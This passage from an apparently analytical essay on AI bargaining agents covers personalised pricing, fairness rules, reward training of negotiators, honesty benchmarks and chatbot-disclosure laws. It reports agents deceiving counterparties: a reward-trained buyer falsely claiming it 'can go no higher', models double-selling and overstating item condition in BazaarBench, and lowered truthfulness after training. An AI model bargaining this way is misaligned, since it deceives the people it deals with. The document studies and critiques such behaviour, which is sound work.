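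The public seems to apply a similar standard to new deals. In one question from Kahneman and colleagues, a photocopying shop cuts an employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour after a local factory closes and other shops start hiring at $7. 83% of respondents considered the cut unfair. But when the employee leaves and the shop hires a replacement at $7, 73% considered the lower wage acceptable. The shop benefits from unemployment in both cases, but the replacement gets the going rate and has no earlier wage to compare it with.

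A market standard is harder to apply to a used guitar or an unusual supply contract, which may have no going rate. It is also hard to say how much pressure is undue. For example, someone who forgot their lunch will pay more for a sandwich than they otherwise would, without having been wronged.

Estimating the least each person will accept also makes it easier to hold a company responsible. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that exploiting someone requires both gaining unfairly and believing, or having good reason to believe, that the gain wrongs them. In most bargains neither side knows who gains more, so it would be odd to blame either. But a company that knows its own reservation price and estimates each customer's has an estimate of how every deal divides the surplus, so it can't easily claim ignorance.

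### Who has a low threshold?

In the invented example, 80 of every 100 people would take $30 or less, but the agent offers them $40 because another 15 would accept $40 and refuse $30, and it can't tell who they are. This protects people who would accept very little, but only until the agent can tell the two groups apart.

Offering people the least they will accept would matter less if those who accept little were just easy-going, but some of them may badly need the money. Whether an agent hurts the poor by working out people's limits depends partly on whether they are selling or buying. Someone selling clothes to pay this week's rent may accept very little, so an agent that knew this would make its lowest offer to them. A poor buyer often can't pay much, so an agent that knew this might charge them less than a rich buyer. But a poor buyer who can't get to another shop may be willing to pay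 a high price.

The best evidence concerns buyers and is fairly encouraging. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarises a study of Liftago, a ride-hailing company in Prague. The researchers used 1.9 million ride requests to estimate how much each rider cared about price and waiting time, then simulated different ways of setting fares. Compared with uniform pricing by the platform, personalised prices left 62.5% of riders better off but reduced riders' average gain by 2% to 3%. The riders most sensitive to price and waiting gained nearly three times as much as under uniform pricing, while those least sensitive to both lost about half their gain.

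*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, a study with the recruitment website ZipRecruiter, has similar results. Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% and reduced customers' total gain, but over 60% of customers benefited.

In the invented example, by contrast, 80% of people lose. The two cases differ mainly in how many people a single price excludes. Under Liftago's simulated uniform prices, only 47% of ride requests led to a trip, so lower fares for some riders could recover many of the lost trips. In the invented example, only 5% refuse the single offer, so few lost deals could be recovered. Personalised offers are easier to defend when a company can show that many people would otherwise get no deal.

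Competition among drivers affected Liftago riders' gain much more than personalised pricing did. On Liftago, drivers bid for each trip and the rider chooses among the bids. In the simulation, replacing the bids with uniform prices set by the platform cut riders' gain by about a third. Personalising those prices then cut it by a further 2% to 3%.

### If people learn to hold out

If an agent offers more to people who hold out for more, it gives everyone a reason to hold out. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, modelled this with 100 human proposers and 100 human responders who tend to copy whoever earns more. Proposers offer either 50% or 10%, and responders either insist on 50% or accept 10%. The researchers then added AI proposers that offer each responder exactly the minimum that responder will accept.

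An AI that offers the least each person will accept gives half to responders who insist on it, so others may copy them. As more responders insist on half, human proposers have to offer it too. When people very reliably copied higher earners, about eight of these AI proposers were enough to make even splits the usual outcome in the long run. AI proposers that always offered half had no such effect, because they gave responders no reason to refuse smaller offers.

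The model may take a long time to reach that outcome. If all the human proposers offer 10%, its payoff formulas imply that there must be more than 25 AI proposers before insisting on half earns more than accepting 10%. With eight, the first people to insist on half lose money, and the change depends on chance. Song and colleagues also assume that the AI never misreads anyone and that people can see who earns more. But customers seldom know what others got, and people in Project Deal didn't seem to notice even when their own deals were worse.

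Older work on the ultimatum game reached a similar conclusion without AI. According to *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game* (2007), cheap and reliable information about responders' thresholds helps an individual proposer but hurts proposers as a group in the long run, because responders end up with more of the surplus. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023) notes that people in models of the game often learn to make and accept very unfair offers, but that this can reverse if everyone knows which offers a responder has accepted before. Responders then have a reason to refuse a low offer, because accepting it would lead to lower offers later.

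The experiment by Huang and colleagues gives some support for this from real bargainers. Buyers who made the offers never earned more by knowing the seller's cost, and knowing it reduced their earnings when the seller also knew what the good was worth to the buyer. Knowing a person's cost differs from knowing the least they will accept. Still, a company that openly works out this threshold for its customers might gain less than the invented example suggests, because customers might refuse offers they would have accepted from a seller who knew less.

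### Four possible rules

A regulator or a marketplace could set no limit on what an agent offers, ban inference about individuals, guarantee people a minimum share of the surplus, or require an even split. The table applies these rules to the invented example, with two versions of the minimum share. The calculations assume that the agent infers people's thresholds perfectly wherever the rule permits and that people don't change their behaviour.

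| Rule | Agent's average gain | People's average gain | Deals that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $74.50 | $25.50 | 100% |
| No inference about individuals | $57 | $38 | 95% |
| At least 30% for the person | $67.50 | $32.50 | 100% |
| At least 40% for the person | $59.50 | $40.50 | 100% |
| Even split | $50 | $50 | 100% |

A 40% minimum is better for both sides than a ban on inference. The agent has to offer everyone at least $40, so it can use what it knows about individuals only to offer more to the five who would refuse $40. But this gives the other 95 a reason to pretend that they insist on $50. If more than 25 of them succeeded, the agent would earn less than it would by offering everyone $40.

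If no rule restricts how hard an agent can bargain, the agent needs to know only the worst price the person will accept, and the person's main defence is to hide or misreport that price. The bike's buyer, who would pay $100, could tell their own agent that their limit is $75. If the seller's agent extracted that figure, it would ask for $75 instead of $100. But if the seller won't go below $80, the buyer loses a bike they would have bought at that price. This defence also favours people who know the market well enough to choose a believable false limit.

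If a rule bans inference about individuals, the agent can still base its offers on overall acceptance rates. But inference is hard to define. A chatbot that lowers its price only when a customer resists is learning about that customer's limit, so a strict ban would end haggling. A narrower rule could let the agent respond only to a customer's bids. Two people who made the same bids for the same item would then get the same replies, which auditors could test by submitting scripted bids.

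A company could get around the rule by sorting customers into groups so small that a group's estimate is in effect an individual one. It could also set a high list price and give personal discounts, which people seem to mind less. When Kahneman and colleagues asked about a car dealer who started charging $200 above list price during a shortage, 71% of respondents called it unfair. Only 42% said the same when the dealer stopped giving a $200 discount, although the price rose by the same amount.

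A company can also let customers sort themselves without collecting data about them. In one of the Liftago simulations, the platform charged every rider more for a faster pickup. According to Microeconomic Insights, this raised its profit by 0.7% to 0.9% over uniform pricing, nearly as much as the 1% it gained by using data on how much each rider minded waiting. But the platform could gain about 8% by also using data on each rider's sensitivity to price, so it would still have a strong reason to want it.

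To guarantee a minimum share, an agent would need to know both sides' reservation prices, and its own principal might lie to it. Suppose the bike's buyer has a right to 30% of the surplus. With a floor of $40 and a ceiling of $100, that is $18, so the seller can charge at most $82. If the seller tells the agent that the floor is $70, the surplus appears to be only $30, so the buyer's share falls to $9 and the seller can charge $91. Nobody can check how much a private seller would miss an old bike. An auditor could check a shop's invoices, though the shop might argue about how much rent and wages to include in its costs.

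A minimum share also wouldn't help the lost hiker, who gets nearly all the surplus even at $1,000. A limit based on what other customers pay would work better, and it would rule out the £5,000 anchor too. For example, the rule could stop a shop's agent from charging anyone more than 10% above the median price of the past month's sales. The agent would need only a record of those sales. A company might evade the rule by selling each customer a slightly different product or bundle, and the rule would help little with one-off second-hand goods.

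An even split also depends on both reservation prices, and each side gains 50 cents for every dollar by which it misreports its own. A seller who claims a floor of $70 instead of $40 raises the price of the bike from $70 to $85. If both sides lie, they may lose the deal. A seller who claims a floor of $80 and a buyer who claims a ceiling of $75 seem to have nothing to gain from trading, although the real surplus is $60.

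Even honest agents can miss the midpoint if each has to guess the other side's limit. In one scenario from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of honesty in bargaining between language models, sellers' floors range from 1.20 to 2.10 and buyers' ceilings from 2.10 to 3.00. A seller with a floor of 2.10 who knew only these ranges would expect the buyer's ceiling to be about 2.55 and put the midpoint at about 2.33. A buyer with a ceiling of 2.20 would refuse that price, although both would gain at 2.15.

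Checking whether an offer is halfway between the last two bids is much easier, but anchoring can shift that midpoint. Keniston and colleagues found that people accept a halfway offer more often than one that is slightly better for them. Anchoring probably works only up to a point, since sellers in the same data were less likely to propose the midpoint when a buyer's bid was extremely low.

An even split can also be unfair because of how someone came to have a low reservation price. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller whose hotel room has been burgled needs cash immediately and would sell a phone for as little as $100. The only buyer would pay up to $200. The even split is $150, although with more time the phone might have sold for $1,000. The philosopher Allen Wood suggests that a government can give people the resources that would make them less vulnerable,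 rather than restrict such deals. A marketplace could do something similar by showing the phone to more buyers before the traveller has to decide.

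## Training an agent to bargain: rewards, written rules and tests

A limit on what agents may offer is useful only if developers can build agents that keep to it. Developers influence how an agent bargains mainly through training and written rules. In reinforcement learning, a model acts many times, a program scores the outcomes, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Xianyu's agent took its persuasion techniques from a list that its designers could edit, but an agent trained by reward can learn tactics that nobody listed.

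### A buyer rewarded for low prices

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer's agent in this way. They used a model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that set a model's behaviour), which is mid-sized by current standards. The seller was a copy of the same model without this training. The two bargained over products from Amazon, 802 in training and 128 in testing. The buyer was given its budget and the seller its cost, and each could send up to six messages. Software stopped the seller from agreeing to a price below its cost.

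After each deal, the buyer's reward was

R = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|.

One of the test products was a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, so the surplus was $32.76. A buyer that pays $30 earns a reward of 26 / 32.76 = 0.79. Paying the full $56 earns 0, and paying only the seller's cost earns 1.

A conversation that ends without a deal also earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget, the conversation stops and the reward is −1. Sometimes the budget is below the seller's cost. Any deal would then exceed the budget and earn a negative reward, so the buyer does best by walking away.

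The formula has no term for honesty, so a lie and a true statement that lead to the same price earn the same reward. It also has no separate term for the seller's share. Whenever a deal could benefit both sides, that share is 1 − R, so training that raises the buyer's reward on a deal lowers the seller's share by the same amount.

### From low bids to persuasion

The training took 60 rounds of 512 negotiations each, about 31,000 in total. Liu and colleagues divide it into four phases:

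1. **Low opening bids (rounds 0 to 12).** The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. It soon learned to start much lower.
2. **Deadlock (rounds 12 to 20).** The bids became so low that the seller kept refusing. Conversations dragged on, and the share of possible deals that went through fell to its lowest point.
3. **Concession (rounds 20 to 30).** The buyer raised its opening bids slightly, and deals recovered.
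4. **Persuasion (rounds 30 to 60).** Opening bids fell again, but this time about 90% of possible deals still went through. Conversations also became longer.

The researchers attribute the last phase to better persuasion. The buyer may instead have learned which series of bids this particular seller would tolerate, regardless of the messages sent with them. Sending the seller the same bids without the messages would help distinguish the two explanations.

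The buyer learned from its rewards how far it could push the seller, though nobody had instructed it to work this out. Very low bids led to deadlock and earned nothing, while slightly higher ones earned a lot. A company that used the same reward in bargains with people would probably get an agent that had learned how little people accept, even if the company never decided to measure this.

The table shows the test results for the trained buyer and three others, all facing the original seller.

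| Buyer | Possible deals made | Buyer's share of the surplus in those deals | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | 73% | 24% | 0.01 |
| Trained model | 92% | 84% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 92% | 44% | 0.40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters | 91% | 37% | 0.34 |

The trained buyer and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made about the same proportion of deals, so almost all of the trained buyer's extra gain came at the seller's expense. With failed deals counted as zero, the seller got an average of 52% of the available surplus against GPT-5.4 and 15% against the trained buyer.

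Against a stronger seller, the training also destroyed some of the surplus. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.41, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. But the trained buyer closed only 75% of deals, while GPT-5.4 closed 91%. By these figures, the buyer gained 0.23 of the surplus and the seller lost about 0.39.

The researchers also tested sellers that pleaded desperately for a higher price. The trained buyer took 70% of the surplus in its deals with them, and GPT-5.4 took 42%. Liu and colleagues call ordinary models' softness towards such sellers "artificial empathy" and treat it as a weakness. That is reasonable if the pleading is a tactic. But someone selling clothes to pay the rent may be telling the truth, and this reward gives the buyer no incentive to take that need into account.

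The same group has since trained sellers. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller with one item bargains with several buyers at once and learns to probe for the one with the highest hidden budget. *Learning to Sell* (2026) extends this to a catalogue of similar products. Finding the buyer who will pay the most can increase the surplus as well as the seller's share of it. If an item costs $20 and two buyers would pay $40 and $60, selling to the second creates $40 of surplus instead of $20. But once the seller has found that buyer, its reward still rises with every extra dollar the buyer pays.

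### What the trained buyer said

Liu and colleagues print two conversations about the cologne. The untrained buyer offers $50, hears that the seller wants $60, and replies that it will pay $56, its "max budget". The $56 is its real limit, so the buyer gives up the entire surplus by offering it.

The trained buyer opens at $10 and says it is "really tight on budget". The seller says it can't go below $30. The buyer tries $25, and the seller asks for $35. In its private reasoning, the buyer notes that $35 is within its budget, but it offers $30 and tells the seller, "I can go no higher." The seller accepts.

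The buyer's claim about $30 is false, because it could have paid $26 more. Its reasoning suggests that this probably wasn't an innocent mistake. But the dishonesty in this conversation also had sources other than training. The buyer's instructions included a sample message that pleaded a tight budget and asked for a price of $10, and the buyer's opening message closely follows it. The untrained seller also made a false claim, since it could have accepted well below $30.

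Neither side invented a rival, a deadline or a defect, but both misstated their own limits, as human hagglers often do. One conversation from each version of the buyer can't show how often the trained agent lies, or whether it lies more than it did before training.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen trained a smaller model to maximise its own share of the surplus. GPT-5.2 then rated how truthful the agents were about their own limits, on a scale from 0 (outright lies) through 2 (withholding information without lying) to 4 (fully helpful even against their own interest). When the trained agent knew both sides' limits and the other side didn't, training lowered its truthfulness score by 0.35 for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers.

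In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the average buyer lost money. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14% of the available surplus in some settings. In one published example, this model's messages were as bland as before training, but its offers went past the other side's limit. The judge may therefore have marked some agents down for extreme offers as well as for false statements. A filter that checked only the agent's words would miss a buyer who agreed to a losing price.

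### Models that concede and people who trade evenly

Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary models bargain softly because developers train them to be polite and cooperative. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Crystal Qian and colleagues show this softness more clearly. They had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then gave AI agents the same starting positions.

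Each player began with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. A chip of any other colour had a private value for each player, between 10 cents and $1. Players took turns proposing swaps, three times each. The people could earn the increase in the value of their chips as a bonus.

The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game. Each kept a list of what the chips might be worth to the other players and removed values that conflicted with how those players responded to offers. It then proposed the swap with the best combination of its own gain and the chance that someone would accept.

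In the games with three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible total gain, and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Across all versions of the game, the Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80%, although they tended to ask for more chips than they gave and other players often refused their proposals. The language models tended to concede, sometimes offering as many as five chips for one, and the other models usually accepted. People mostly proposed swapping equal numbers of chips.

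Trading equal numbers of chips doesn't necessarily split the gain evenly. Suppose a green chip is worth 50 cents to both players, and one player, who values blue chips at 90 cents, swaps a green chip for a blue one. That player gains 40 cents. The other player gains 30 cents if they value blue chips at 20 cents, but only 5 cents if they value them at 45 cents. People in this game couldn't see each other's values, so they may have judged the split by the number of chips instead, much as hagglers use the midpoint between two bids.

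The Bayesian agents' success doesn't prove that they would take more from people, because each kind of player traded only with its own kind and the percentages are group totals. The Bayesian groups found more of the available gains partly because their agents accepted any swap that left them better off, even a lopsided one that a person might have refused. The language models in the comparison also date from 2024, before most of the training described above.

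### Changing the reward

A developer who doesn't want the agent to lie or take nearly all the gain from a deal can change what the reward measures. Suppose an agent that has learned five tactics is buying a used bike for someone who would pay up to $100, from a seller who would accept $40.

| Buyer's tactic | Chance of a deal | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer $50 and falsely call it the limit | 90% | $45 | $9 |
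| Offer $50 without a false claim | 70% | $35 | $7 |
| Offer $58 and falsely call it the limit | 100% | $42 | $18 |
| Offer $58 without a false claim | 95% | $39.90 | $17.10 |
| Offer $70 without a false claim | 100% | $30 | $30 |

Different rewards favour different tactics:

| What the reward measures | Best-scoring tactic | Average cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain | $50 with a false claim | – |
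| Buyer's gain, minus $6 for a false claim | $58 without a false claim | $5.10 |
| Buyer's gain, but zero if the seller gets under 30% of the surplus | $58 with a false claim | $3 |
| Buyer's gain with both changes | $58 without a false claim | $5.10 |
| Total gain of both sides | $58 with a false claim, or $70 | $3 or $15 |

**A penalty for false statements** has to be larger than what the agent gains by lying. Here the best dishonest tactic earns $5.10 more than the best honest one, so a penalty above $5.10 is enough if the developer catches every lie. If only half are caught, the penalty has to be more than $10.20.

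Some lies are easy to catch during training. The developer knows the budget, so a program can flag an agent that says its limit is $30 when it could pay $56. The program can catch an invented rival or defect only if the simulation also records who else is interested and the bike's condition. Even then, the agent may learn to mislead without saying anything false, for example by saying that $50 is a lot for a bike like this.

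Agents may lose little by being honest, at least if they are untrained models. In the tests by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, agents that knew both sides' limits made misleading claims but still got only 28% to 42% of the surplus. The less-informed side got the rest, apparently because it opened with ambitious offers and the better-informed side gave way. An honest agent might therefore do well by asking for more.

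A floor on the counterparty's share costs the buyer $3 and doubles the seller's gain from $9 to $18. The floor alone doesn't stop the lying, because the agent can still make the same false claim at $58. A floor is easier to apply in training, where the developer knows both limits, than in use, where the agent has to guess the seller's limit.

**A reward for joint gain** is $60 for every completed sale of the bike, whatever the price. The agent then has no reason to resist a price of $99, which would leave its principal with a gain of only $1. A compromise is to count the seller's gain at half its value. The highest-scoring tactic is then to offer $58 with a false claim, because a lower offer risks losing the deal. But when a deal is certain, taking another dollar from the seller still raises the reward by 50 cents.

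Joint gain is more useful when the two sides bargain over several terms. In the earlier cart supplier example, each extra day before payment was worth less to Walmart than it cost the supplier. An agent rewarded for joint gain would promise the 60 days' notice but ask for no extra days. This raises the total gain from $675 to $1,300 but leaves Walmart $200 worse off than with no deal. If the supplier also cut its price by $700 over the year, Walmart would gain $500 and the supplier $800, compared with $175 and $500 in the original deal. The reward should therefore combine joint gain with a minimum for the principal, or the agent may give away the principal's money to increase the total.

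A marketplace can't change the reward of an agent that someone else trained, but it can penalize lying in other ways. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) concerns one of them, reputation penalties. Here too, a penalty that catches only some liars has to be larger to deter the rest.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Companies that deploy a bargaining agent often start from a general model, which its developer has already trained to follow certain principles. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the principles they use.

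Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to help the people it works with or for, and society, without acting deceptively. It applies its standard of honesty to everyone Claude deals with and counts deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf as unprofessional. A Claude agent buying the cologne could refuse to reveal its budget, but it shouldn't falsely claim that $30 is the most it can pay. Because it would be working for the buyer, it wouldn't have to find the seller a good price.

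OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines fixed rules with defaults, some of which users or developers can override. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, list honesty among the default behaviours it covers. The Model Spec discusses honesty mainly as something the model owes its user. The cologne's seller isn't the agent's user, so it is less clear how much this protects the seller. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the changes named in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern matters such as teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, not the people an agent bargains with.

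The companies also differ in how much they leave to the model's judgement. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules, though it concedes that rules can make behaviour "more predictable, transparent, and testable". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a formal framework for how models should behave. In bargaining, strict rules are easier to test, because a program can check whether an agent misstated its budget but can't easily check whether it was considerate. Neither company's document sets a minimum share of the surplus for the other side, so a model could follow either one and still offer people the least they will accept.

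Written principles don't guarantee honest bargaining. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, all five general models averaged well below 2 for honesty, even without extra training. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest average, 1.11, while both of OpenAI's models scored about 1.36. One Claude seller overstated its minimum price by about $1 for an item worth only a few dollars. These results suggest that a model can break its developer's stated principles in an ordinary negotiation. They are weak evidence that one company's models are more honest than the other's, because the differences were small and the judge was an OpenAI model.

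Guo and Wolfe's test suite measures how well models follow the Model Spec. Developers could publish similar results for bargaining. They would give a model a known limit, run it through hundreds of negotiations, and count how often it misstated that limit or invented a fact. They could repeat the test with a principal who asks the model to lie.

### Double-selling in a simulated market

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a simulated second-hand marketplace with 100 agents. They ran three versions, each using a different model, for 30 simulated days. They then made copies, put a tested model in charge of 20 agents in each, and ran each copy for another seven days. The software recorded who owned each item, its condition, and what its seller had promised.

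The ordinary instructions told agents to list only goods they owned and to describe them truthfully, but all five tested models still tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. GPT-5.5, for example, promised its only tablet to two people. The agents may often have lost track of their stock, but an accidental double promise is just as bad as a deliberate one for the buyer who waits for an item that has gone to someone else.

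When the researchers added sales targets and deadlines, attempts at double-selling rose from 71 to 107. Part of this increase came from a rise in agreed deals, from 1,457 to 1,921. Attempts per 100 deals rose from about 4.9 to 5.6. The simulated marketplace didn't reserve an item once its seller accepted an offer. Doing so in a real marketplace would prevent most double-selling without any change to the models.

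In another set of runs, the researchers told the tested agents to exploit other traders, for example by listing goods they didn't own or overstating an item's condition. For the deals that tested agents agreed to as sellers, the table shows how many both sides confirmed as complete even though the item was unavailable or its condition was overstated.

| Tested model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
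|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

GPT-5.4's attempts to overstate an item's condition rose from 2 to 677, while the number for GPT-5.5, from the same company, hardly changed. A marketplace would therefore have to test each model, because it can't infer how an agent will respond to a dishonest principal from who developed it.

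Every trader in BazaarBench was a language model with an invented personality, and the goods existed only as records. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer and the agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* also bargained only with other models. The results show what agents will attempt, but not how often people would believe them or refuse a price that a language model accepts. BazaarBench also measures honest dealing rather than fair prices, so an agent could pass all its checks and still take nearly all the surplus.

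The earnings suggest that a marketplace could remove much of the reward for cheating. Tested agents made an average of $20 a week under ordinary instructions and $33 when told to exploit others, mostly by selling goods they had never held. Wang and colleagues recalculated the results assuming that any buyer who inspected an item before confirming would notice the problem and refuse it. Average earnings fell to $17.65 and $18.18 respectively, so cheating gained the agents about 50 cents a week. Under the instructions to exploit others, every remaining bad deal involved shipped goods, which buyers could not inspect before confirming. For those sales, a marketplace could hold the payment until the buyer has opened the parcel.

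## Telling people they are bargaining with an AI

Buyers who can inspect an item before they pay are hard to cheat, whatever the seller's agent has learned to do. Knowing more about the agent can also protect people. Most laws on the subject require an agent to tell people only that it is an AI, but there are at least five things it could disclose:

1. It is an AI.
2. It acts for a particular person or company.
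3. It can or can't make a binding deal.
4. It used certain personal data to choose its offer.
5. It is trying to find the least the person will accept.

### What people could do with each disclosure

Someone who knows that a negotiator is an AI can take two days to answer without keeping a person waiting, ask for a human, or check a surprising claim before relying on it. They can also stop making concessions just to be polite.

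People most need to know whom an agent acts for when it looks like a neutral helper. Suppose a mattress shop's chatbot offers to "help you find a fair price". A customer who thinks it works for them may mention that they could pay up to £900, which they would not tell a negotiator they knew was working for the shop.

An agent's authority affects when the other side should make its last concession. If a cart maker agrees to a 3% price cut with a chatbot that can't bind its principal, a manager may then ask for another 1%. A cart maker who knew this could have offered the chatbot 2% and saved the other 1% for the manager. Authority also matters after the two sides agree on a price. Xianyu's AI reportedly cut prices without permission. A buyer who knew that the seller still had to confirm the price wouldn't hire a van to collect a sofa until the seller did.

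If a customer learns that a shop raised its price because they visited the page three times, they can check the price on another device or ask a friend to check it. They can also correct mistakes, such as the shop confusing them with a richer person at the same address. Separate laws on price disclosure cover some of this.

The last disclosure would give people a reason to refuse a first offer. In the earlier example of deals with a $100 surplus, an agent that could read acceptance thresholds offered $10 to some people who would otherwise have received $40. Someone who knew how the agent worked could hold out for more. But the disclosure would have to state that the agent estimates each person's own limit and offers just enough to meet it. "We try to get the best price" would not be enough, because every haggler does that.

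### When a sales bot identified itself

The best-known evidence on how customers react to a bot that identifies itself dates from before ChatGPT. In a field experiment reported in *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 people to receive tightly scripted sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. The chatbot identified itself at the start, later or not at all. The people were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS.

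The published abstract of *Machines vs. Humans* reports that bots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers and four times better than inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. So if 20 in every 100 customers bought from the undisclosed bot, about 4 would buy from one that identified itself, which is roughly how many would buy from an inexperienced worker.

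Customers thought the bot knew less and had less empathy when they were told it was a bot. Luo and colleagues attribute the lost sales to this perception, since disclosure did not change the bot's competence. The effect was weaker when the bot identified itself late in the conversation, and among customers who had experience with AI.

These results may not hold for bargaining agents in 2026. Far more people have used AI now than in 2019, so if experience still softens the reaction, the drop in purchases should be smaller. The company also called the customers, whereas someone who clicks a "Negotiate Price" button has chosen to haggle. And the experiment measured whether people bought, not how good a price they insisted on. If people accept worse offers from an AI, as Vijayakumar and colleagues found, a shop whose chatbot identifies itself as an AI might lose some customers but get higher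 prices from those who stay.

### Is a lost sale a reason to stay silent?

A company that believes the 2019 figures has a reason to hide that it uses a bot. Temple University's Fox School (2020), where two of the researchers worked, publicised the study under a headline that recommended chatbots for sales as long as nobody reveals that they are chatbots. A company that discloses voluntarily may also lose business to rivals that don't. A disclosure law that applies to every company removes that disadvantage, which is a good argument for having one.

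The lost sales are a poor argument against disclosure. In the example, 16 customers in every 100 buy only because they don't know they are bargaining with an AI. A bike seller who mentions a cracked frame also loses sales, but few people would think that justifies hiding the crack.

Opponents of disclosure can reply that a crack makes the bike worse, whereas the undisclosed bots did the job as well as proficient workers. If the product was good for those 16 customers, their prejudice against machines made them worse off. Customers also don't have a right to every fact that would change their decision. If some people bought less from black salespeople, for example, a company wouldn't have to tell them each caller's race in advance.

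But a company keeps quiet about its sales callers' race to protect them from discrimination, and a sales bot has no job to lose. Customers may also have good reasons to avoid a bot, however competent it is. They may not want to give a program their financial details, or may want to speak to somebody who can be held to a promise. If customers underestimate the bot, the company can tell them that the bot has the same information as the best staff.

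Luo and colleagues present late disclosure as a way to reduce the lost sales. In a bargain, though, the customer could have revealed how much they would pay by then.

### California's two laws

California's first bot law took effect on 1 July 2019, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot*. Its main provision, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, forbids anyone to use a bot online to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a purchase or sale. Someone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously isn't liable.

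Breaking the law therefore requires two kinds of deception, one about whether the customer is talking to a person and one about the content of the messages. A mattress shop could give its chatbot a human name and photograph in the hope that customers will take it for a person. If everything the chatbot writes about the mattress and the price is true, the shop can argue that it deceived nobody about the content. That defence is much weaker if the chatbot invents another buyer.

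The law protects any "person", not just consumers, so it appears to cover business suppliers. It applies to purchases as well as sales, so using a bot to buy can violate it. The law sets no penalty of its own, but public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law. The California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025) would have amended the bot law, but a committee shelved it in August 2025.

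California has since passed a simpler rule for large companies, AB 1609, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Focal News, *California's 2027 Law Blitz*, 2026). According to Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026), businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. On request, they must also try to connect the customer to a human within 15 minutes during business hours, or make an appointment within one business day. Reaching a human may not get the customer a better price, though, if only the chatbot can give discounts.

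Under AB 1609, prosecutors won't have to prove intent to deceive. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) summarises the final version as requiring disclosure whenever a reasonable person might think the chatbot is human. The law also bars companies from presenting their chatbots as human. Only public prosecutors can enforce it. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, written before the final vote, gives maximum penalties of $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones.

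Haggling probably counts as customer service under AB 1609. Faisal (2026), in *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*, reports that the law covers AI systems that give human-like responses for service or support around the sale or delivery of goods. The law probably doesn't cover bargaining with suppliers, since a firm that sells shopping carts to a retailer, for example, isn't the retailer's customer. The law applies to businesses that provide goods and services to customers, and an April version, described in the California Assembly's *AB 1609* (2026), defined a customer as a natural person living in California.

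### Utah and Maine

In Utah, a business generally has to tell people they are dealing with an AI only if they ask. The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, requires them to ask clearly and unambiguously whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. "Are you a bot?" would presumably qualify, but "Who am I talking to?" might not. The rule therefore helps only people who already suspect they are dealing with an AI.

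The rule covers consumer transactions, so it probably doesn't protect business suppliers. It also applies only to AI that produces unscripted output with little or no human oversight, which would probably exclude a chatbot as tightly scripted as Walmart's first one. People in licensed or state-certified occupations have a stricter duty to tell clients, at the start and without being asked, when they use generative AI for high-risk interactions such as financial or legal advice.

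A business can't face enforcement under Utah's disclosure rules if its AI identifies itself clearly at the start of the conversation and throughout. Otherwise, each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500, and breaching an order can cost up to $5,000. The same chapter of the code also bars a business from defending a breach of consumer law by arguing that its AI made the illegal statement. In 2025 Utah set the disclosure rules to expire on 1 July 2027, according to Vensure's *Utah Amends Generative AI in Consumer Transactions*.

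The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) forbids anyone to trade with a consumer through a chatbot, or any other computer technology, in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human. Trading this way is lawful if the business gives the consumer a clear and conspicuous notice, which it must do even if the consumer doesn't ask. A business can break the law without meaning to mislead anyone, even with a scripted chatbot. The law doesn't mention business suppliers.

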